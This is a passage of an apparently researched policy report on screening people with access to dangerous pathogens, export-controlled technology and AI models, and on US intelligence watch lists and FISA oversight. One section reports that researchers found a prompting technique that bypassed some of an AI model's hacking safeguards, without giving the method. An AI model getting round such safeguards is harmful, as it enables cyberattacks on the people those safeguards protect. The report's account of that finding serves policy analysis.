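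The National Research Council reached similar conclusions later that year. To show why screening tests fail when the people being sought are rare, it borrowed an example from an earlier study of lie detectors. In the example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and the polygraph is considerably more accurate than the evidence suggests is realistic for screening. If examiners set it to catch eight of the spies, it also flags 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it to flag only about 40 loyal employees, eight of the spies pass. Psychological tests have the same problem, and they may also measure the wrong thing, since studies have found no more mental illness among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population.

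Both bodies put more faith in colleagues and managers. According to the Council, people planning an attack usually give warning signs, but others tend to miss them without training. It described how the US airline pilots' union handles worries about a pilot's fitness. Trained volunteers talk to the pilot in strict confidence, keep no written records and never represent the pilot to management. Pilots can therefore raise a concern about a friend without putting that friend's job at immediate risk.

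The case for stricter screening rests mainly on Ivins. His colleagues saw warning signs and said nothing, so relying on colleagues had already failed in the case that prompted the debate. The NSABB acknowledged in a footnote to its report that it wrote its advice without a briefing on how the Army had judged Ivins's reliability. Two years later, the behavioural panel recommended that anyone seeking or keeping a security clearance be required to waive medical privacy, and that investigators learn to follow up signs of mental illness. Its members thought that reading Ivins's existing file would have been enough, without a test that predicts terrorism.

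Public confidence mattered too, and scientists who vouched for one another were unlikely to reassure people who feared the pathogens they studied. Biosecurity specialist Amy Smithson told the NSABB in *Remarks of Amy E. Smithson, PhD* (2009) that researchers are comfortable with lethal pathogens because they know the safeguards, while the mere mention of anthrax or plague frightens many policymakers and members of the public.

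The two sides were partly answering different questions. The NSABB was right that no test can pick out a future attacker from thousands of scientists, and the panel showed that one employer had failed to carry out checks it had already paid for. Better background investigations would fix that failure, but they would also exclude some harmless people with psychiatric histories and might discourage others from seeking treatment.

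### Extra checks for the most dangerous agents

Both advisory bodies had wanted the government to divide the list by risk, so that the strictest rules would cover fewer laboratories. President Barack Obama ordered this in July 2010, and regulations in 2012 created a "Tier 1" for the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, including anthrax, smallpox, plague and the Ebola virus.

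Before people can work with a Tier 1 agent, the FBI must check them and their institution must assess their suitability. The institution must also keep assessing them afterwards and have a system for staff to report problems in themselves and their colleagues. Each institution designs its own procedures and doesn't have to use a polygraph or a psychological test. These rules are a compromise between the NSABB's position and a national reliability program.

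In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions, or 52 per cent, were registered for at least one Tier 1 agent. The 18 refusals that year came only from the FBI's checks and exclude anyone an institution turned away on its own assessment. The new system depends heavily on self-reporting and colleagues' reports, which failed in Ivins's case.

### Whether the rules drove researchers away

The NSABB's warning about lost talent was a prediction. Dias and colleagues tested an earlier version of the same concern in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by examining research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. They found that the numbers of papers and authors grew, but authors came and went more quickly than in a comparison field, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding.

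Government spending on biodefence rose sharply after the letters, which makes these results hard to interpret. The new money may have attracted more people than the rules drove away, and some of it paid for buildings and equipment that would not lead to papers for years. The study also came too early to measure the effect of the Tier 1 checks.

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 105 institutions gave up their registration between 2015 and 2024, and that the number registered has generally fallen. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which could mean that their research had changed or that the paperwork was no longer worth the trouble. The number of approved people nevertheless rose by 3.5 per cent that year. Overall, the evidence suggests that the rules made research slower and more expensive, but it does not show the exodus that the NSABB feared.

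### People outside registered laboratories

The government revised the list of agents in January 2025 and has proposed changes to the reporting of select agent discoveries. Inspectors issued 164 final reports in 2025, according to APHIS, the Agriculture Department's inspection service, although the program ran only limited operations from 1 October to 12 November, during the federal government shutdown.

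These checks do not cover people who never work in a registered laboratory. The FBI checks a person when an institution requests their access to a listed organism, so isolating anthrax from soil or an infected animal would not trigger a check. Smallpox is an exception because it no longer exists in nature and only two official repositories hold the virus.

Laboratories that aren't registered to hold select agents still come across them regularly. In 2024, they made about 360 reports of finding one, typically while testing a sample from a patient or an animal. They must then register, destroy the sample or send it to a registered institution. Until they do, people the FBI has never checked may be handling it. Unregistered laboratories also employed 876 of the 945 people who received medical attention after possible exposures that year. None of these accidents caused illness, but they show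 that many people handle select agents outside the screening system.

Skills are even harder to track. Researchers who leave a registered laboratory keep what they learned there, and many people who could make a dangerous pathogen have never needed approval. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a figure of 30,000 people who could make one, more than three times the number on the US list. Many people on that list are technicians and students who could not. AI assistance could increase the number of capable people who are not listed.

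## Export controls applied to people

The select agent rules bar citizens of a few countries from handling dangerous pathogens. US export law restricts people by nationality much more widely. It is meant to keep militarily useful technology away from rival states, and it applies to people as well as cargo because an engineer can memorize a design and take it abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to control who could use two AI models.

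### When showing someone a design counts as an export

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Letting a foreign engineer inspect a production line can count, as can a conversation. The employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same information to the engineer's country, so it may need one to show a design to a Chinese engineer but not to a British one. Published information and most research intended for publication are exempt.

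The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Its *Deemed Export FAQs* say that a person's nationality is generally determined by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so BIS treats an Indian citizen who has settled permanently in Britain as British. The rule does not cover US citizens, green card holders or people with asylum. A Chinese engineer who gets a green card can therefore see designs that previously required a licence, even if the engineer's loyalties have not changed.

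Officials also search for people's names on the Consolidated Screening List, a catalogue of parties under export restrictions, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). A person's employer matters as well as their nationality. In an example from the bureau's FAQs, a US company hires an Indian engineer from an organisation on the Entity List, which names bodies that need special permission to receive US technology. If the engineer has left that organisation, the ordinary rules apply, but if the engineer is only on sabbatical, the company needs a licence even for technology that it could otherwise share with any Indian citizen.

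The State Department, which controls weapons exports, keeps a separate watch list of more than 229,000 entries. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that officials reviewed 65,677 name matches in the 2022 fiscal year. They began 305 checks on the people and organisations receiving exports, so most of the matches cannot have led to a check.

### One engineer's case, from job offer to licence

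Suppose an American chipmaker offers a Chinese engineer a job that requires seeing controlled designs. The steps below mostly follow the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024).

1. The company makes the offer. Export law does not regulate hiring, but when the company petitions for a skilled worker's visa, it must certify whether the job will require an export licence.
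2. The company applies for a licence covering that one engineer. It sends a passport, a visa and a work permit, with a letter explaining exactly what the engineer will do with the technology.
3. It adds a resume covering education, jobs, publications and military service, and has to explain any gaps. Officials use the resume to judge whether the technology might reach someone else.
4. It also submits a technology control plan, which sets out who may see controlled information and how the company will keep everyone else away from it.
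5. BIS may send the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee.
6. BIS approves the licence if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions.

The engineer then signs a promise not to pass the technology on without permission. The company reports once a year on the engineer's job and immigration status until the engineer gets a green card.

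Until the decision arrives, the company must keep the engineer away from the controlled work. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Applications involving China have tended to take longer, averaging about 77 days in the 2022 budget year against 40 for all applications, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Most of those applications concerned shipments of goods, so these averages are only a rough guide to the engineer's wait. Exporters surveyed for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported much longer waits than the official average, though semiconductor exporters were overrepresented.

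A technology control plan has six parts: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to adopt such plans but change what they log. A conventional plan logs who opened which file. An AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, so a company would have to log what employees ask the model and what it answers. Khawam and Schnabel would combine this logging with their risk-based vetting of staff.

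### Screening for contacts as well as nationality

Weapons technology comes under stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) introduced Section 126.18, which treats nationality differently. It covers foreign companies and governments that receive American defence technology and employ people from third countries. Earlier rules had caused friction with allies, partly because asking employees about their national origin raised human rights and privacy concerns.

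A foreign employer can satisfy section 126.18 either by requiring employees to hold a security clearance from its own government or by having them sign a non-disclosure agreement and screening them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lists what to look for, including regular travel to such a country, a home or salary there, business relationships, and recent or continuing contact with its agents or nationals. Nationality alone does not rule anyone out, but an employee who has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, is presumed to be a risk.

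A person's foreign ties are better evidence than a passport, since checking them could catch a French engineer on a Chinese company's payroll. But this check still takes nationality into account indirectly. A Chinese engineer who phones friends in Shanghai and visits every summer has regular travel and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and so do many people who would never steal anything.

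Khawam and Schnabel cite section 126.18 as an example for AI companies to follow, but it does not govern American employers' own staff. ITAR policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so they expect that AI companies may have to keep Chinese employees out of some tests in which researchers try to get weapons-related information from an AI model.

### What the licensing system has achieved

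The Bureau of Industry and Security refuses few of these licences. In 2022 it considered 112 deemed export applications for Indian nationals, approving 102, denying one and returning nine without a decision. It said these made up 7.7 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 1,450. As with select agents, a low refusal rate does not measure how many dangerous people were approved. Companies may also avoid applying when they expect a refusal.

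Because so few licences are refused, the system depends on companies obeying the licence conditions. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that Commerce approved 822 deemed export licences in the 2001 budget year but had no effective way to check whether companies complied. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023) recounts that GAO recommended a monitoring programme in 2002 and that there still wasn't one nine years later.

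The Inspector General was most concerned about a newer gap. In October 2022 the government restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the equipment that makes them, and related technology. It exempted deemed exports, so American companies could show the newly restricted technology to Chinese employees in the United States without a licence. Officials had decided that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk of theft. They expected companies to protect their own secrets, but BIS had no programme to check whether they did. The Inspector General didn't dispute the exemption, and in 2024 BIS agreed to do more to reduce the risk.

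For some of the hardware technology most important to AI, the government judged that the drawbacks of licensing people by nationality would outweigh the benefits.

### Visa checks and the China Initiative

Scientists can face a nationality-based check before they reach the United States. Under a programme called Visas Mantis, consular officers send some visa applications from people in sensitive fields to Washington for a security review. In a GAO sample of spring 2003 cases involving science students and scholars, reviews took 67 days on average. By November 2004 the average had fallen to about 15 days, after the government added staff and improved how agencies shared information. Much of the earlier delay was evidently administrative, since these changes shortened the reviews without ending the checks.

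The Justice Department's China Initiative did more lasting damage. The department started it in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, but never clearly defined which cases belonged to it. Guo, Aloe and Hao built a database of the cases for *MIT Technology Review* and counted 77, only 19 of which included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act (*The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, 2021). Of the 148 people charged, 130 (88 per cent) were of Chinese heritage, and 40 had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. The number of convictions understates the strength of the evidence, because many defendants were in China, out of reach of American courts, and others were still awaiting trial.

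Some of the thefts were serious. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. Another jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist who had taken secret formulas for drink can coatings from Coca-Cola and another employer. She was a US citizen, so the deemed export rule would not have applied to her. Such thefts continued after the initiative ended. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with Chinese start-ups.

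The cases against academics were often weaker, and many concerned paperwork. In January 2021 the FBI arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on charges that included hiding Chinese connections when he applied for Energy Department funding. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials told them that the application had not required him to disclose those connections. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, whose first trial had ended without a verdict. A jury did convict Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment scheme.

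Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that prejudice drove the prosecutions. But he thought grouping them under China's name had helped create the impression that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. The department continued to prosecute espionage by China and other states under a broader strategy.

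### Fear and departures among scientists of Chinese descent

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on scientists in *Caught in the crossfire*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who held tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022:

- 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
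- 61 per cent had felt pressure to leave the United States.
- 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them.
- 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer it. Because scientists who feel pressure to leave may still stay, Xie and colleagues also tracked departures, using the addresses on scientists' papers. Among scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States, about 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 left in 2021. The share of leavers who went to China rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

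Departures were already rising well before 2018, as Chinese universities grew richer and recruited more actively, and the pandemic makes the last two years harder to interpret. But departures sped up after the initiative began, and the survey answers suggest that fear was one reason. If fear caused even a modest part of the increase, a programme meant to stop knowledge reaching China led some people to take their knowledge there.

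### The senators' call for a ban at the national laboratories

Some politicians think that screening is still much too lenient. In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese citizens from its 17 national laboratories, whose research ranges from nuclear weapons to AI. *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, puts the number approved for access in the 2024 budget year at about 3,200, not counting green card holders. In a follow-up letter that June, published by Senator Mike Lee's office (2026), Lee and Cotton cited Energy Department figures showing that Chinese nationals made roughly 1,900 short visits and 1,300 long research stays and held about 2,100 jobs in the 2025 budget year.

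The senators gave three reasons why vetting was not enough. There were too many applicants for the department's counterintelligence staff to check, China hides its scientists' links to the Communist Party, and the Chinese state can compel even a loyal researcher to hand over what they have learned. The first reason could equally justify hiring more investigators. The third is the hardest to answer because it applies even to researchers with no bad intentions. The Chinese state can threaten a scientist's parents a year after a background check finds nothing wrong.

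Witnesses and senators had debated the matter the year before at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). Paul Dabbar, who had overseen laboratories in the first Trump administration, testified that Chinese employees had stolen inventions and taken them to China to sell. He wanted to extend a ban already in force at the three nuclear weapons laboratories to all the others. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, agreed that espionage was a serious threat but pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who helped build the first atomic bomb, came from countries at war with the United States.

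Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee introduced a bill in March 2025 that would exclude scientists from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba unless officials granted a waiver. The bill was stuck in committee in June 2026, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from Lee's office.

### June 2026: a licence to use an AI model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

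At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, in any country, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

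Commerce justified the controls by citing an unacceptable risk that the models would help foreign military intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. The administration also maintained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

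Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the bypass as narrow and complaining that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model the company tested could do the same.

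The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised since 2009 that using software remotely, without receiving its code or underlying technology, is not an export. The department relied on a military intelligence rule that applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

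On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted. Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government on a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

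Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. His letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He kept the option of restoring the controls.

The order worked as an emergency stop only because Anthropic could not apply it as written. If the company had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access. The government's two later steps did not rely on nationality. It first trusted named organisations, including their foreign staff, and then accepted better safeguards and a promise of cooperation.

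### Nationality as a stand-in for intent

Nationality is some evidence of whether a person might spy for a state. China recruits among its own citizens, legally requires them to help its intelligence services, and can pressure their families. But nationality is weak evidence about any one person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 100 of the people holding the 2,100 jobs in the June letter was passing secrets to Beijing. A ban would remove 21 spies and 2,079 people who were not spying.

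A ban based on citizenship would miss other people who pose a risk. Family pressure works just as well on a green card holder or a naturalised citizen, and the deemed export rule covers neither. Some spies also have no connection by birth to the country they help. A rule against Soviet citizens would not have stopped Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, or Theodore Hall, an American, who both gave the Soviet Union secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project.

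Broad exclusion would be especially damaging in AI. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. They also cite a count in which 38 per cent of authors at top AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. Many of the researchers in the first estimate are now citizens or permanent residents, so the deemed export rule affects far fewer than 70 per cent. But researchers deciding where to build a career may reasonably worry about future orders as well as the current one. Khawam and Schnabel also cite reporting that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models before the June letter.

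Nationality is a much poorer guide to who might commit catastrophic misuse than to who might pass technology to a foreign government. A government that wants a rival's technology has an obvious reason to recruit its own citizens, but someone who wants to kill very large numbers of people could come from any country. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, was an American with authorised access to anthrax, so export controls would not have applied to him.

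## Intelligence agencies' watch lists and the oversight that followed

Intelligence agencies usually choose in secret whom to watch, so the people on their lists cannot contest a mistake or even learn of it. US agencies kept such lists for decades before a Senate investigation exposed them in 1975 and 1976. Congress responded by creating a special court and permanent oversight committees, and later added inspectors general and a privacy board. By late 2026, the board was down to one member and the main surveillance law had lapsed.

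### Oppenheimer and Fuchs

The FBI opened a file on the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in March 1941, before he joined the atomic bomb project. He had attended a gathering with Communist Party officials, and his brother, his wife and his former fiancée had belonged to the party. The FBI put him on a list of people to consider detaining in a national emergency. After he became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, Army security officers followed him, opened his mail and listened to his calls. In July 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered them to clear Oppenheimer anyway because he thought him essential.

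Oppenheimer gave investigators real grounds for suspicion. A friend, Haakon Chevalier, had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he reported the approach months late and invented parts of the story to protect Chevalier.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb programme after the war, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. A former congressional aide had written to the FBI that he was probably a Soviet agent. During the hearing that followed, the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's calls with his lawyers and passed reports to the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. In June 1954 the commission agreed by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due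 to end.

Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision on Oppenheimer's clearance in December 2022, saying the commission had broken its own rules. She did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance. The best evidence on his loyalty comes from Soviet files. John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev used notes from the KGB's archives for *Spies* (2009) and concluded that Soviet intelligence had tried to recruit him and failed.

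Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union despite early warnings to the British security service, MI5. He had joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. When he started secret work on the atomic bomb in 1941, MI5 had two reports that he was a communist. MI5 discounted one because it came from Nazi officials, and Britain badly needed physicists. Fuchs contacted Soviet intelligence within months. He later worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe, and gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In 1946 some MI5 officers wanted him removed from secret work, but their superiors overruled them. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet telegrams in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950.

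For the authorities, Oppenheimer was a false alarm and Fuchs was a spy they missed. No adjustment of the standard would have fixed both errors, because they had much more evidence of communist ties against Oppenheimer than against Fuchs. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs would also have excluded Oppenheimer, and the project would have lost its scientific director. The telegrams worked better because they were evidence of spying itself, whereas party membership was only a rough sign of who might spy.

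### How the lists grew

In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies, after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. The Church Committee published its final reports in April 1976. Three of the programmes it described began with a fairly narrow purpose and expanded without any outside check.

The FBI's Security Index grew out of a list, started in 1939, of people to arrest if war came. In 1943 Attorney General Francis Biddle ordered the FBI to stop using that list. He thought it was "impractical, unwise, and dangerous" to judge in the abstract how dangerous someone is. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, renamed the list and told his staff to keep it secret. The committee found that at one point the list named at least 26,000 people.

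A companion list, the Reserve Index, covered people the FBI thought less dangerous but influential. Its top category included teachers, union organisers, writers, lawyers, doctors and scientists. The FBI added Martin Luther King Jr. in 1962, and in the late 1960s it extended its indexing to leaders of black nationalist groups and the student left. In 1971 Congress repealed the law that authorised emergency detention, but the FBI kept a list under yet another name until the committee's investigation.

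The FBI went beyond watching people with COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", which it started in 1956 to disrupt the Communist Party. Recent Supreme Court rulings had made the party harder to prosecute. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and spread rumours that loyal members were informers. The FBI extended the programme to the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, black nationalist groups in 1967 and the student left in 1968. It did not keep a count of the people affected, but the Church Committee counted 2,370 separate actions.

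COINTELPRO became public only because burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed them to newspapers. One page carried the word "COINTELPRO" without explanation. Hoover shut the programme down the next month. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for the documents and got the first of them in 1973.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, ran Project MINARET. In the early 1960s other agencies began asking the NSA to search its intercepts for the names of Americans who had travelled to Cuba. In 1967 the Army asked whether foreign governments were behind antiwar protests and riots, and the lists soon filled with protesters. The NSA's director, Lew Allen, told the Church Committee in October 1975 that between 1967 and 1973 the lists had held about 1,200 American names, plus about 450 on a separate list for drug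 trafficking. The NSA sent out its reports with no mark showing where they came from. It ended the project in 1973, after the attorney general questioned its legality. An internal history declassified in 2013 named some of the people on the lists, including Martin Luther King Jr., the boxer Muhammad Ali and Senator Church.

Agencies kept names on their lists even when investigations found nothing. The FBI investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People for more than 25 years, looking for communist influence, although a report in the first year had said that the association tended to avoid communists. Adding a name took an agency almost no effort, while removing one risked being wrong about that person, and no outsider could ask why a name was still there.

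### A court for surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required agencies to get a judge's approval before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The Congressional Research Service describes the procedure in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

1. A federal officer writes an application that describes the target and swears to the facts that justify the surveillance.
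2. The attorney general approves it.
3. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews it, normally without hearing from anyone on the target's side. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the phone or account in question.
4. The order runs for a limited time, after which the government has to apply again.

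The Chief Justice chooses the eleven federal judges who serve on the court. In 2025 its individual orders covered an estimated 606 targets, of whom 49 were "US persons", meaning citizens, green card holders and some American organisations, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Those 49 are far fewer than the 26,000 on the Security Index.

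Critics call the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp because it refused only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. That figure leaves out applications that officials withdrew or rewrote after the court's staff raised objections. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that the court had required substantive changes to 24 per cent of applications in a recent three-month period. Ordinary criminal courts also refuse very few wiretap applications. A high approval rate alone cannot show whether the court is too lenient or officials bring only strong cases.

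The court sometimes refuses applications. In January 2025 it rejected an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique, because the bureau had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place or facility the FBI wanted to monitor.

A more serious weakness is that the judges depend on what the government tells them. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported in December 2019 that the applications contained 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA, which made some of his dealings with Russians look less suspicious. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source", and later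 pleaded guilty to doing so. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation. The Justice Department eventually conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked a valid basis.

Horowitz then checked a sample of 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them, and he found errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25. The Justice Department judged only a handful of the errors important. So the Page case was unusually bad, but careless paperwork was common, and the judges had noticed none of it. A 2024 law now requires officials to give the court any evidence they know of in the target's favour.

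### Searching for Americans in foreign intercepts

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US companies. The surveillance court approves the general procedures once a year, and agencies then pick targets without a court order for each one. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before.

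The list of purposes has also grown. For years the court's approvals covered foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and in 2025 the court added drug trafficking. MINARET had also expanded into drugs, but this time Congress had changed the law openly and the court could object. The court refused the first application in February 2025 because the rules for handling Americans' information were not strict enough, and approved a corrected version in April.

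Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they collect an American's messages when that person writes to a target. FBI staff can then search the collected data for an American's name or email address without a warrant. This comes close to targeted monitoring of that person, and the FBI has often misused it. A court opinion written in 2022 and released in 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches, mostly from 2020 and early 2021. The searches included people suspected of joining the attack on the Capitol, people arrested at racial justice protests, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors said that foreigners might be trying to influence the campaign, but Justice Department reviewers found sufficient foreign links for only eight of the search terms.

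In 2021 and 2022, the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2024 Congress wrote these rules into law and tightened them. Every search for an American now requires a written reason and approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit each one within 180 days.

*FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, shows that the number of searches fell sharply. Each year in the count runs from December to November.

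| Year | FBI searches using Americans' details |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures count all searches, proper and improper. An internal FBI audit found that the share of searches meeting the standard rose from 82 per cent before the changes to 96 per cent afterwards. If 4 per cent were still improper in 2025, that would be about 300 searches. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the widespread improper searching of earlier years had stopped. But the office also described a filtering tool that let staff pull up a particular person's messages, and the FBI had not been recording use of the tool as a search.

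The numbers are a poor measure for other reasons too. The FBI counts each search term once, however often staff use it, but if one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, it counts all 50. ODNI attributes the fall partly to "individual caution" among staff, some of whom may now avoid lawful and useful searches. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026), supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers show.

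### Committees and inspectors general

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The committees control budgets and can see secret programmes, but their members often cannot tell the public what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir ... Not wittingly." Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programme.

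Inspectors general are investigators inside a department who report to Congress as well as to its head. A 1978 law created the first large group of them, and the CIA got one with similar legal independence in 1989. In the Page investigation, Horowitz's staff could compare the applications with the FBI's own files and question the agents who wrote them, which a court cannot do. But they did so three years after the first application, so the inquiry could expose the surveillance of Page but not prevent it.

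The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including those for the Defense and Energy departments, which run the two reliability programmes for nuclear weapons staff. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, and he gave neither. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to order reinstatement. Horowitz was not among those dismissed.

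### An oversight board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes and publishes what it finds. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. It has five seats, and no more than three members may come from one party.

The Board was most useful in 2014, when it reached opposite conclusions about two NSA programmes. It found no case in which the bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation, and most of its members thought the programme illegal. Congress ended it the next year. The Board found Section 702 valuable, and identified about 30 cases in which information collected under it had been the first sign of an unknown terrorist or plot. Its support for Section 702 was somewhat more credible because the same people had condemned the phone programme.

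In 2023 the Board's three Democrats wanted searches for Americans to require a judge's approval. Its two Republicans, including Beth Williams, disagreed.

Trump removed the three Democrats in January 2025, leaving Williams as the only member. Just Security, a law and policy journal, wrote that the Board could not take on new projects without a quorum. Two of the removed members sued. Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned* (2025) reports that Judge Walton, who had left the surveillance court by then, ruled in May that the president had dismissed them unlawfully. The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit (2025) declined to reinstate them while the appeal was pending. It reasoned that the public is harmed when a court wrongly shields officials from the president's supervision.

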